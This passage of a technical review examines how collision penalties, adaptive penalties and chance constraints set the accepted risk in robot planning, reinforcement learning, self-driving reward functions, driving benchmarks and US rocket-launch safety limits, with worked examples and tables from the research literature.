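| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2989.5 | 13.87%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1547.1 |
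| Ant | 36.7%, 1313.1 | 16.6%, 1012.2 | 16.7%, 957.2 | 15.2%, 1031.5 |

A penalty of 0.1 left two robots above the limit and took the other four far below it. Of those four, the Ant lost less than a quarter of its reward and the HalfCheetah lost all of it. The paper's explanation is that a robot that can earn a lot needs a larger penalty to stay within the limit, and the same penalty can eliminate the reward of a robot that earns little. The reward at stake is the saving in the break-even rule.

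Some of the figures reflect failed training rather than a trade-off. The Humanoid used more torque with a penalty of 100 than with none. A higher penalty can't make an optimal policy incur more of what it penalises, so training must have failed to find an optimal policy. Fixed penalties are therefore even less predictable in reinforcement learning than in planning, because the outcome also depends on whether training finds a good policy.

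The case for the adjusted penalty is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The adjusted penalty brought five of the six robots to within two percentage points of the limit, but three of those ended slightly above it. It did badly on the Walker2d, where training with no penalty met the limit and earned more than five times the reward. The fixed penalties were also far apart, with none between 0.00001 and 0.1. A designer who searched that gap might have found a value that worked well for a given robot, but the search would not have given one value for all six.

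### Robots that learn to stand still

A heavy penalty can stop a learning robot from attempting a task that would be worth the risk once it was trained. Suppose reaching the goal earns 10, a collision costs 20 and ends the run, and standing still earns nothing. Setting off is worthwhile when the collision probability p is below one third, because 10(1 − p) is then more than 20p. A trained robot that collides in 5% of its runs earns 8.5 on average. With the same penalty, a beginner that collides in 60% of its runs loses 8 on average, so it does better by standing still and gets no practice at avoiding obstacles.

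*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* describes a drawback of fixed penalties. Rewards grow during training, so a large penalty may outweigh them at the start, and the program quickly settles on a poor policy that satisfies the limit. The Swimmer nearly stopped using its motors at a penalty of 100. The HalfCheetah still applied about 14% torque but earned no reward.

More recent numbers come from *NormGym* (2026), a benchmark for whether agents learn to follow social norms. The agents earned 10 for each advance towards a goal and lost 0.1 per step. In one condition, they also lost 5 for a collision and 20 for breaking a norm. On the training layouts, these two penalties cut task success from 100.0% to 10.7% with one type of neural network, and from 98.3% to 16.0% with another. Joint success, the benchmark's stricter measure, rose only from 6.7% to 8.0% and from 8.7% to 12.7%. On new layouts,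 task success also fell, and joint success didn't improve.

The paper offers the agents' frequent waiting as a possible explanation. The penalties for collisions and norm violations were always added or removed together, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop in task success came from the collision penalty. But the tradeoff was clearly bad, because the agents lost most of their task success and gained only a few points of joint success.

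*RLVP* (2026) calls this outcome the inaction trap. In a controlled test, agents that received penalties but no reward for completing the task ended every training run with zero success. The learning worked correctly in this extreme case, because an agent with nothing to gain does best by doing nothing. Agents rewarded only for the outcome solved their tasks but broke many rules. The paper recommends using the outcome reward as the main learning signal, with the penalty only guiding it, and pairing each penalty with a credit for the correct behaviour.

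Designers sometimes add a reward for movement to prevent stalling. The service robot in *TASC* (2026), which drives among pedestrians, earns a little for moving forward, gains 50 for reaching the goal, and loses 50 for either colliding or running out of time. This scoring can make the robot too willing to risk a collision. If it is about to run out of time, waiting scores −50. A dash for the goal that ends in a collision with probability p scores 50(1 − p) − 50p on average, which is better than −50 for any p below 1. On these three numbers alone, the robot should accept any risk short of certain collision. The learning algorithm softens the effect by adding an estimate of what the robot would have earned after the time limit, but the paper still discusses the choice of scoring as one that reduces safety.

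Training can also end in constant collisions. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a robot arm that has to reach a target among pillars. In preliminary runs, which ended on collision, the arm came to collide every time unless its reward included an extra term for keeping its distance. The paper treats this as a failure to learn. The arm may also have been crashing to end the run, since it loses reward at every step for its distance from the target and for the time it takes.

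The final design made the learner trainable, but collisions no longer stop the arm. The arm passes through the pillars and loses 0.2 for each step inside one, much like the vehicle in the 2013 experiment.

### Adjusting the penalty to an acceptable risk

A designer can choose an acceptable level of risk and have the training program adjust the penalty to match. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving can be profitable. If the designer sets a maximum collision rate instead, the program raises the fine for as long as the car exceeds that rate.

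*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei behind those tasks, gives two reasons for working this way. The first is that no one can check before training whether a given penalty corresponds to a given safety requirement. The second is that even a penalty that eventually produces a safe robot does not limit accidents while the robot is learning. This second problem is minor in a simulator but serious for a robot that learns in a factory.

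Adjusted penalties can also fail during training. Achiam and colleagues tested a program that started the penalty at zero and raised it after each violation. The ant robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, after about 350 rounds of training. Its safety costs then rose faster than the penalty. Starting the penalty at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but substantially reduced its reward, a milder form of the overcaution caused by a heavy fixed penalty. The designer doesn't have to guess the final penalty, but still has to choose its starting value and how fast it changes.

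Their method recalculates the penalty from scratch at every update, and in their tests it stayed closer to the limit. But two years later, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, found that it performed poorly on the Safety Gym tasks compared with the simpler method of adjusting the penalty gradually.

Gradual adjustment is now a standard method. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as often the most practical way to train a policy under constraints. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses it for robots controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. It repeats the reason given in 2017, that with a fixed penalty the balance between task and safety is sensitive to a hand-picked number.

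Current research is mostly about making the adjustment steadier. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, for any policy, the mathematically best penalty is zero if the policy is under its limit and as large as possible if it is over. A small change in the measured cost can therefore switch the penalty from one extreme to the other. The paper's method replaces the switch with a smooth response. According to *CSPO* (2026), a common variant that adds a squared penalty on violations can make the adjusted penalty grow rapidly and oscillate, and often needs careful tuning for each task.

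These difficulties have led some designers to return to a fixed penalty. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), on training language models to be safe, uses a constant penalty instead of an adjusted one, but applies it only when the average safety cost exceeds a stated limit. A policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so the penalty can be heavy without making the model more cautious than the limit requires. The designer still has to choose both the limit and the penalty, and the penalty must be large enough to outweigh any reward gained by exceeding the limit.

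Tuning the penalty also doesn't remove the differences in risk between places, because it normally controls only the average. Suppose a program had tuned the penalty in the 2013 experiment until the mean risk over all obstacle positions was 3.1%. It could have settled on a penalty of 100, which meets that limit exactly but gives a risk of 0.9% for one position and 12.15% for another. Someone who always meets the obstacle in the second position would face about four times the mean risk. The same problem applies to the Safety Gym tasks, because they rearrange the obstacles at the start of every run and the program trains one policy for all the arrangements.

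*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this objection in general terms, arguing that one adjusted penalty combines the risks of all states into a single limit and cannot guarantee safety in any particular state. Recent methods instead train a second neural network that sets a separate penalty for each state. This addresses that problem but makes training less stable, because changing the penalty in one state also shifts the penalties in others and amplifies the oscillations that adjusted penalties already have.

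## Collision penalties in self-driving reward functions

In reinforcement learning for driving, the car earns reward for progress, speed or comfort and loses reward for a collision. The ratio between these amounts implies an acceptable collision rate, which the designer may never have calculated. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated it for other researchers' designs in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They reviewed 19 papers, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and stopping conditions, so they contacted the researchers who wrote the other nine.

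### A parked car and a crash

Knox and colleagues' first test compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. They presume that all stakeholders would prefer the parked car. They added up the rewards for each trip without discounting, which was possible for nine of the ten reward functions. Under seven of those nine, the trip that ended in a crash had a higher total than staying parked.

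The table shows six of the nine. The first four fail the test and the last two pass.

| Task and route length | Penalty for a collision | Parked | Crash halfway | Full trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, 1 km | 0.00002 for total damage, plus 2 for leaving the lane | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout, 125 m | 10 | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Motorway, 1 km | 10 | 0 | 673.9 | 1,357.9 |
| Town driving by turn commands, 1 km | 100 | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
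| Turn at a junction, 20 m | 10 | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Driving among pedestrians, 40 m | 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) | −120 | −2,342 | −31.4 |

Three of these functions have a collision penalty of 10, but only one passes. On the roundabout, the car earns 5 points every tenth of a second at its best speed, so two tenths of a second of driving offset the penalty. At the junction, the car earns only 1 point, for arriving, so the same penalty is larger than the most it can earn.

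The totals depend on route lengths and speeds that Knox and colleagues often had to assume, but most of the margins are too wide for those assumptions to change the result. Discounting doesn't reverse it either. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a car in the first row that drives at 60 km/h still collects about 160 points before it crashes. Knox and colleagues say that one of the seven failures, a racing game, shouldn't be judged by road standards.

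All nine functions give a full trip a higher total than a crash, so a car that can arrive safely should do so. The test therefore does not show that a trained car would crash on purpose. The failure concerns a car that can't yet drive safely, because under seven of the functions, a policy that crashes on every trip scores higher than one that stays parked.

### Kilometres per collision

For the two functions that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated how often the car would have to succeed before driving was worth the risk. Let G stand for the total reward of a trip. Driving and parking tie at the success rate p for which

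G(parked) = p × G(full trip) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

This is the indifference point from the break-even rule, stated as a chance of success instead of a chance of collision. To compare it with human driving, they converted it into a distance:

kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length.

If a car completes a trip with probability p and otherwise crashes, on average halfway through, it drives p/(1 − p) + 0.5 route lengths per crash. Suppose staying parked scores 0, a full trip scores 10 and a crash scores −15. Driving and staying parked then score the same when 10p − 15(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 60%. At that rate the car completes 1.5 trips per crash, so on a 1 km route it drives 2 km per crash. Any policy that crashes less often than that scores higher than staying parked.

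For the junction, p is 83.5%, so driving is worthwhile even if almost one turn in six ends in a collision. That is one collision per 0.11 km. For driving among pedestrians, p is 96.2%, or one collision per 1.02 km. (The paper's appendix prints a crash total of −515.71 for this function, but its own formula gives −2,342, and only the second number leads to the published result.)

The human comparison uses police-reported collisions of US drivers aged 16 and 17 and assumes that a driver over the legal alcohol limit has 37 times the usual risk. None of the nine functions requires safer driving than this estimate for a drunk 16- to 17-year-old. The strictest accepts a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often, which implies an estimate of roughly 2,000 km per collision for the drunk teenager.

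The factor of 2,000 rests on some harsh assumptions. The route is a single 40-metre junction or curve, whereas a kilometre of human driving includes a lot of easy road. The assumed crash also happens at 1.35 metres per second, about walking pace, although this penalty grows with the square of the speed. If the car met such a stretch once per kilometre, the function would require about 26 km per collision for driving to beat parking. If the crash also happened at 10 metres per second, it would require about 1,100 km, and a faster crash could raise the requirement above the teenager's distance per collision. The other eight functions cannot be defended this way. The junction function would require only 5 or 6 km per collision on the once-per-kilometre assumption, and under the seven that failed the first test, parking is never the better choice, however high the collision rate.

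The reward functions in published research are not evidence of what deployed cars optimise. Most of these researchers trained their cars in simulators, and a company may use a different reward, add fixed rules to it or have no reward function at all. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes planners for self-driving cars as traditionally rule-based. The available evidence on cars on public roads is about outcomes. California, for example, requires companies to report every collision and how often the autonomous mode disengages. Knox and colleagues note that both counts leave out how difficult the driving was.

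### Why designers keep the penalty low

Mild penalties have a reasonable defence: under a heavy penalty, a beginner that keeps crashing can learn not to drive, like the robots that learned to stand still. *DriveMind* (2025) reports results for two comparison methods that were penalised for collisions but not rewarded for progress. One settled on near-zero speed, and the paper says the best strategy for the other is often to stay put.

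Knox and colleagues reply that the defence confuses defining good driving with helping the learner. The reward function should define what counts as good driving, which does not change as the learner improves. To help with learning, a designer could decide on the true collision weight first, begin training with a much smaller one, and raise it in steps to the true value. Starting from a policy that already drives fairly well would also help.

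The reply is persuasive about the final weight, since what a policy needs early in training can't justify how much risk it tolerates once trained. But Knox and colleagues did not test the schedule, and they list a demonstration as future work. Other researchers have had trouble with penalties that change during training, which suggests that the schedule would take some care.

The two stationary cars in *DriveMind* earned nothing for progress. A designer who rewards progress can raise the collision penalty further before the car stops moving.

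### Tuning by trial and error

The research teams behind eight of the papers told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards. All eight chose a set of terms, trained a car, looked at how it drove, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied.

This tuning catches gross failures, which may be why Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. But the weights suit the algorithm, roads and training time that the designer used. If another team compares several algorithms on the same reward, the one used for tuning has an advantage. Tuning also doesn't involve checking what collision rate the weights imply, so a designer can end up with a car that drives well in the simulator and a reward that scores crashing on every trip above staying parked.

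Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found the same habits in a wider set of papers. They write that hand-set collision penalties are hard to interpret and that designers have no intuitive guidelines for balancing the weights. The only procedure they found for checking a driving reward was Knox and colleagues' eight manual checks, which include the two tests above. They consider even these checks hard to apply in complex traffic.

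Knox and colleagues suggest stating every term in money, so that the terms need no weights. The reward for a trip would be the change in expected net profit, summed over everyone the trip affects, with harms valued at what people would pay to avoid them. They were surprised at how much of this valuation others had already done. Governments, for example, publish official values for preventing a death. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving system that used such an objective, and they did not build one.

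Other people can check a collision penalty stated in dollars, though it can still be wrong. An insurer can say whether $3,000 is sensible for a dented door, which nobody can do for a penalty of 10 points.

The benefits of a trip are hard to measure. Most reward functions increase the reward for progress in proportion to distance, so a taxi that always stops halfway gets the same progress reward as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Most passengers would prefer the second. A car that crashes halfway also gets half the progress reward of a full trip, although its passengers have not reached their destination.

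### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

A car may also crash because the penalty for waiting grows too large. Suppose an obstacle blocks the road and the car loses a little reward for every second without progress. A human driver would wait, but the car's accumulated penalty for waiting eventually exceeds the collision penalty, and driving into the obstacle becomes the better choice. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) uses this example, taken from Knox and colleagues, to motivate a new reward. The new reward has no penalty for running out of time. It deducts between 25 and 50 points for a collision, depending on speed, and also penalises the car for getting too close to other vehicles.

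Cars trained with the closeness term collided less often than cars trained without it, with the other reward parameters unchanged. At junctions with half the maximum traffic, the term cut collisions from 35.5% of runs to 19.6%. In full traffic, it cut them from 62.7% to 38.8%, which is still very high. The collision penalty stayed the same, so it can't have determined these rates alone. A penalty that arrives only at the moment of impact gives the car little information about the mistakes that led to it. Cars trained with the term also left the road more often, in 7.3% of runs instead of 0.2% at half traffic. The scale factor of 50 for collisions and arrivals was again chosen by trial and error.

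Jaeger and colleagues use a much simpler reward. The car earns 100 points for a full route, in proportion to the distance covered. A collision ends the run and deducts 1 point, a penalty they keep small so that a policy early in training doesn't score worse for driving than for staying parked. A car that crashes halfway scores 49, more than the 0 it would get for staying parked, so this reward fails the first test. But it doesn't penalize waiting, except through discounting. If an obstacle permanently blocks the road, driving into it loses a point and gains nothing, so the car should wait.

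In the earlier cases, a robot crashed because ending the run avoided its remaining costs. Here, ending the run discourages crashing, because the car has only rewards ahead of it and a crash forfeits them. A collision loses the car 61 points with 60% of the route left but only 2 with 1% left, although the damage is the same.

The trained car still collided far less than Roach, an older system with a more elaborate reward. Its collision rate was 0.36 for vehicles and 0.01 for pedestrians, compared with 2.42 and 0.45 for Roach. Much of the improvement probably came from training on 300 million samples instead of 10 million. In a smaller comparison before this increase, the new reward gave a driving score of 38 out of 100 and Roach's gave 34. So a reward can fail the first test and still produce a car that collides comparatively rarely, provided the car can learn to finish its routes. These results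 come from simulation, and Jaeger and colleagues leave the transfer to real cars for future work.

*Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no collision penalty. A crash ends the run, so the car loses only the rewards it would have earned afterward. The stated purpose is to keep the car from becoming too cautious around obstacles and track edges.

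Other recent designs still use a fixed penalty for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) awards 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If staying parked scores 0 and only these terms count, driving has the higher expected score as long as the risk of hitting a vehicle is below 71%, or the risk of hitting a pedestrian or cyclist is below 62.5%. The reward for progress raises both limits.

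*Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) takes off 500 points for a collision and gives 200 for reaching the goal. By the same calculation, the limit is 29%, which looks much stricter. However, the reward also includes a speed term that takes at least 5 points from a stationary car at every control step, and the run ends after ten seconds of driving too slowly. If the car makes ten decisions per second, standing still for those ten seconds loses it at least 500 points, as much as a collision would. A car behind a permanent obstacle would then have little reason to avoid driving into it.

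A fixed penalty is the same for a scrape in a car park and a high-speed crash. *How to Brake?* (2025), which studies emergency braking between a vehicle in front and one behind, uses a penalty that grows with the relative speed of the impact. Braking can then reduce the penalty even when the car can no longer avoid a collision.

Some researchers set low penalties deliberately. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) trains many simulated cars together and, to get a varied mix of drivers, draws each car's collision weight at random between 0 and 1. Each car receives its weight as an input. The collision penalty is the weight times (1 + 0.1 × speed in metres per second), and each waypoint on the route earns 0.25. At 10 metres per second, a car with a weight of 1 loses the value of eight waypoints in a collision, and a car with a weight of 0.1 loses less than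 one. A collision ends the run only for cars with a weight of at least 0.5. The reckless cars are there for the others to practise against, so their low penalties aren't evidence of what the researchers consider safe.

*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in chunks of 3.2 seconds. A collision anywhere in a chunk sets that chunk's total to −5, regardless of what the car had already earned in it, and removes all credit for what might have followed. Within a chunk, a crash therefore always scores worse than standing still. The car may still risk a collision because the penalty is finite. If a clean chunk earns 5 and standing still earns 0, driving has a higher expected score than standing still at any collision risk below 50%.

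### How benchmarks score a collision

Researchers compare driving systems on shared benchmarks, which also need a penalty for collisions. Some benchmarks subtract points that the car can offset by making progress, while others score the whole run as zero. The table shows the highest possible score out of 100 after one collision for which the car is at fault.

| Benchmark | Pedestrian | Vehicle | Static object |
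|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 2.1 | 50 | 59 | 62.5 |
| Bench2Drive | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| NAVSIM | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| VehicleArena | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CARLA is a widely used driving simulator with a public leaderboard. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the score is the percentage of the route completed, divided by 1 plus a sum of coefficients for infractions. The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle and 0.60 for a static object. A collision does not end the run, so a car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route scores 50, the same as one that drives perfectly but stops halfway. A car that never moves scores 0. Each further collision of the same kind lowers the score by less than the one before. Hitting a second pedestrian lowers it from 50 to 33, and hitting a third lowers it to 25.

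A car can still score higher by waiting than by hitting a vehicle. If a scripted scenario blocks it for four minutes, the simulator clears the way and applies a coefficient of 0.4, so the car can score 71, compared with 59 for the collision. But a separate rule ends the run if the car takes no action for 180 seconds.

The previous version multiplied the score by a factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) found that this gave poor drivers a reason to stop early. For example, a car that hits one vehicle in every quarter of its route would score 15 after the first quarter, then 18, 16 and 13, so it would do best by stopping halfway. Under the new formula, the scores are 15, 21, 24 and 26, so the car does best by finishing the route, even though that means four collisions instead of one. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language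 Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) describes the change as a strong incentive to complete the route.

Bench2Drive, which runs 220 short routes in the same simulator, still multiplies a route's score by a factor for each infraction. *SafeDrive* (2026) lists the factors as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle and 0.65 for any other collision. Driving too slowly has a factor of 0.70, so two such infractions lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) notes that most recent papers use a protocol that reports slow driving separately. It also describes the success rate, which counts only routes without any infraction. A car that finishes a route after hitting a vehicle gets a score of 60 but adds nothing to the success rate, so readers need both measures.

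NAVSIM uses recorded traffic and scores four seconds of driving at a time. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) explain in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* that an at-fault collision multiplies the score by 0, or by 0.5 if the car hit something like a traffic cone. The rest of the score weights progress at 5, keeping a safe time gap at 5 and comfort at 2. A stationary car in nobody's way can therefore score 7 out of 12, or 58%, while a car that has hit a cone can score at most 50%. Jaeger and colleagues report that nuPlan, the older benchmark that NAVSIM's scoring follows, also gives a zero for a collision.

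*VehicleArena* (2026) starts each run at 100 and deducts points for faults such as a near miss with a pedestrian (20) or a turn without signalling (10). An at-fault collision or a red-light violation sets the score to 0. Progress can't make up for a zero, but later faults can't lower the score any further, so a car that has run a red light can then hit a pedestrian without any effect on its score.

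Scoring a run as zero when the car collides is still a finite penalty once researchers average over many runs. A collision can remove no more than one run's score from the total, so a planner tuned to the average will still accept collisions if it gains more points elsewhere. In NAVSIM, a car that drives perfectly except for a collision in 40% of its runs averages 60, while a car that always stands still averages at most 58.

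## Bounding the probability of failure

A designer who wants a particular collision risk can give the planner that number instead of a penalty. The planner then looks for the policy that minimises

E[C], subject to: probability of at least one failure during the mission ≤ Δ.

This requirement is a chance constraint, and Δ is the risk bound. With Δ = 1%, at least 99% of missions must finish without a failure. The planner minimizes expected cost only among policies that meet this bound, so savings in time or fuel cannot justify a risk above Δ. A plan that is certain to collide violates any bound below 100%, so the planner rejects it however much time or fuel a detour would take.

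Ono and colleagues used a planner of this kind in the simulated room with the narrow passage. The planner took the passage with a 10% bound, the detour with a 1% bound, and the safer version of the detour with a 0.1% bound. Tightening the bound from 10% to 1% tripled the cost, and the planner would still have taken the detour if the cost had risen a hundredfold.

A bound of zero leaves the robot parked, just as an infinite penalty did. *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) describes this problem in road vehicles, where a planner that tolerates no collision may find no acceptable path and halt the vehicle.

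The same difficulty arises with failures other than collisions. *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly, 2024) plans routes for a solar-powered rover that drives into permanently dark areas near the Moon's south pole. Random faults stop the rover for a while, and if it spends too long in the dark, its battery runs out. With one fault per five kilometres on average, a five-kilometre drive has an 8% chance of three or more faults, and no battery can outlast every possible number of them. A rule that the rover must never run out of power would therefore keep it out of the dark. Instead, the planner visits as many scientific targets as it can while keeping the probability of mission failure below a stated limit. In the paper's illustration, this planner sends the rover out of the dark area early after one fault. A planner that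 ignores the chance of another fault sends the rover on to the next target, and the rover is lost after a second fault.

### Limits on a mission, a step and an average

A limit of 1% can allow very different amounts of risk, depending on what it applies to. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, distinguish a limit on the whole mission from a limit on each time step. They warn that a robot can satisfy the limit at every step and still run a high risk over the mission. The table assumes a mission of 100 steps and a robot that uses its whole allowance:

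| Limit | Probability of at least one failure in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 1% for the mission | 1% |
| 1% for each step | 1% to 100%; about 63% if the steps are independent |
| An average of 0.01 steps in failure per mission | 0.01% to 1% |

If a robot takes a 1% risk of failure at each of 100 steps, and the steps are independent, it gets through all of them safely with probability 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Without independence, the mission risk can range from 1%, if a run that fails at one step fails at all of them, to 100%, if no run fails more than once. If a designer halves the time step but leaves the limit at 1% per step, the robot can take that risk twice as often.

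The last row is an expectation constraint, which limits an average rather than a probability. The risk it allows depends on how long collisions last, and ranges from 1% if they last a single step to 0.01% if they last all 100.

A constrained MDP can bound the probability of failure by limiting the average number of steps spent in failure. If that average is at most Δ, the probability of failure is also at most Δ, by Boole's inequality. Ono and colleagues object that constrained MDPs can limit only expected values and so cannot guarantee such a bound, which is too strong, and Ono used this guarantee in the later paper on space exploration. The objection does hold for averages of other quantities. A limit of $100 on average damage allows a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 scrape or a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100,000 crash.

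Wang and Gros point out that researchers use "joint chance constraint" for a limit on the probability of failure in a single step, over a whole mission, or over the short period that a planner looks ahead. A reader who finds a 1% bound in a paper has to check which of these it means.

### Official limits for rocket launches

US rules for rocket launches contain limits on both averages and probabilities. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, in the text current in August 2026, an operator may start a flight only if the risks stay within these limits:

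| Who or what is at risk | Quantity | Limit per launch |
|---|---|---|
| The public as a whole | Expected number of casualties | 0.0001 |
| Any one member of the public | Probability of becoming a casualty | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Staff of neighbouring operations, together | Expected number of casualties | 0.0002 |
| Any one member of that staff | Probability of becoming a casualty | 1 in 100,000 |
| Aircraft | Probability of impact with dangerous debris | 1 in 1,000,000 |
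| A critical asset | Probability of losing its function | 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000 for a critical payload |

The limit for the public as a whole excludes people in aircraft and the neighbouring staff. The part of the code that contains these rules now governs all commercial launch and reentry licensing, according to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2026).

The collective limit constrains an expectation, and the individual limit bounds a probability. If 100 people each face a risk of one in a million, the launch reaches both limits. The collective limit is stricter when more people are exposed, and the individual limit is stricter when fewer are. The individual limit prevents an operator from concentrating the whole permitted risk on one household near the launch pad.

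An expected number of 0.0001 casualties could mean a one-in-10,000 chance of injuring one person or a one-in-a-million chance of injuring 100. The rules therefore add a separate requirement for unlikely disasters. The operator can meet it by being able to abort the flight, by demonstrating that the vehicle is reliable enough, or by showing that any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause at most 0.001 expected casualties if it happened, however unlikely it is.

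All these limits apply to a single launch, so the total risk they allow in a year grows with the number of launches, just as the risk a per-step limit allows over a mission grows with the number of steps. SpARC, a rulemaking committee that advises the FAA, counts more than 900 licensed launches so far. If each had used the full collective limit, the expected total would be 0.09 casualties. The FAA presented the committee with an alternative, an annual risk budget for the whole industry, but the members did not agree on it. The committee also notes that the current limits reflect those that federal launch sites adopted more than 15 years ago, and it wants the FAA to consider raising them.

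### Dividing the bound between steps

To check a mission bound exactly, a planner needs the probability that the robot is safe at every step of the same run. For a robot that moves in continuous space, this is an integral over all the steps together, and it has no closed form. Ono and colleagues avoid the integral with Boole's inequality. The planner gives each step t its own limit δ_t and makes sure that

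δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_T ≤ Δ.

If every step stays within its limit, the mission stays within Δ, whether or not failures at different steps tend to occur together.

A limit on a single step is easy to enforce. Ono and colleagues assume that the disturbances follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, so each limit corresponds to a minimum distance between the planned position and the edge of the obstacle:

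| Limit for one step | Safety margin, in standard deviations of the position |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 |
| 0.001% | 4.26 |

The planner can now treat the problem as if nothing were uncertain. It enlarges the obstacles by the margins and looks for the lowest-cost path around them. At each step, it also has to choose which edge of each obstacle the vehicle should stay beyond. The number of combinations and the computing time both grow exponentially with the number of obstacles.

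The simplest division gives every step an equal share of the bound, but this can leave most of it unused. Suppose the bound is 1% over ten steps, and the path passes close to an obstacle at only two of them. Equal shares of 0.1% require a margin of 3.09 standard deviations at both. The other eight steps are in open space and carry almost no risk, so the mission's total risk is only about 0.2%. If the planner instead gives nearly 0.5% to each of the two close steps, the margin falls to about 2.58 standard deviations, so the path is shorter and still meets the bound.

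Choosing the shares to minimise the cost is known as risk allocation. Ono and colleagues explain it with the example of a racing driver whose probability of hitting a wall must stay below 0.1%. Driving close to the wall shortens the path at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver keeps a wide margin on the straights and uses the permitted risk at the corner.

### What risk allocation achieved

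Ono and colleagues tested several ways of enforcing a 1% bound on the probability of failure, using 100 random obstacle positions. The square, the obstacle's size and the disturbance were the same as in their experiment with penalties, but this vehicle had momentum. They estimated each plan's actual risk from a million simulated runs.

| Method | Mean probability of failure | Mean cost | Mean computing time |
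|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised shares, allowing for steering corrections during the run | 0.96% | 0.666 | 54.8 s |
| Optimised shares, without corrections | 0.95% | 0.672 | 25.0 s |
| Equal shares | 0.022% | 0.726 | 0.42 s |
| Planning against 100 sampled disturbances | 12.4% | 0.635 | 41.7 s |

The optimised shares gave a lower cost than equal shares for every obstacle position. With steering corrections, the average saving was 8%, but the planner took 44 times the risk, because a chance constraint treats all plans within the bound as equally acceptable. The calculation also took 60 to 130 times as long. For a robot that has to replan several times a second, equal shares may be the only practical choice of the two.

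The sampling method had the lowest cost because it broke the bound. It draws 100 possible sequences of disturbances and looks for the best plan that fails in no more than about one of them. A finished plan with a true risk of 12.4% would almost never pass this test on 100 fresh samples, but the planner chooses its plan using the samples, so it can find a path that suits those 100 and few others. Using more samples would fix this, but the computing time grows too fast. With 300 samples, one obstacle position took over an hour and a quarter, and with 1,000 the computer ran out of memory.

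The optimised shares are part of a larger program, the p-Sulu Planner, which also decides when the vehicle should reach each waypoint. Ono and colleagues gave it a course with obstacles, two waypoints and a time limit of 15 minutes, and estimated each plan's risk of hitting an obstacle from ten million simulated runs:

| Bound on hitting an obstacle | Measured probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.53% |
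| 0.1% | 0.0964% |
| 0.001% | 0.00095% |
| None (an older planner that ignores uncertainty) | 94.1% |

The older planner, Sulu, left no margin because it assumed that the vehicle would move exactly as commanded. Its shortest path touched the obstacles, so almost any disturbance caused a collision.

With each bound, the p-Sulu Planner used about 95% of the permitted risk. At the smallest bound, 0.001%, that means roughly 95 collisions in ten million runs. Chance alone would change that count by about ten, so the simulation can't rule out a true risk slightly above the bound. The assurance that the risk stays within the bound comes from Boole's inequality and the assumed bell curve, and it covers only the vehicle's positions at the time steps.

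A user can also set different bounds for different kinds of failure. In a simulated air taxi flight along the coast of Massachusetts, Ono and colleagues allowed a 10% chance of missing the scenic region and a 10% chance of failing to use the right runways, but only a 0.01% chance of entering a no-fly zone.

### How cautious Boole's inequality is

Adding up the step risks overstates the risk of the mission if some runs fail at several steps. If the steps are independent and their risks sum to 1%, the true risk is about 0.995%, so the planner is only slightly more cautious than it needs to be. The overestimate is largest when a failure at one step always means failure at all of them. A planner that divides a 1% risk limit equally among 100 steps would then produce a true risk of 0.01%.

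According to Ono and colleagues, most robots are close to the favourable end, because hitting an obstacle at one step does not usually imply hitting it at others. But this depends on the time step. With a finer time step, the method counts the same collision more often, so it becomes more cautious.

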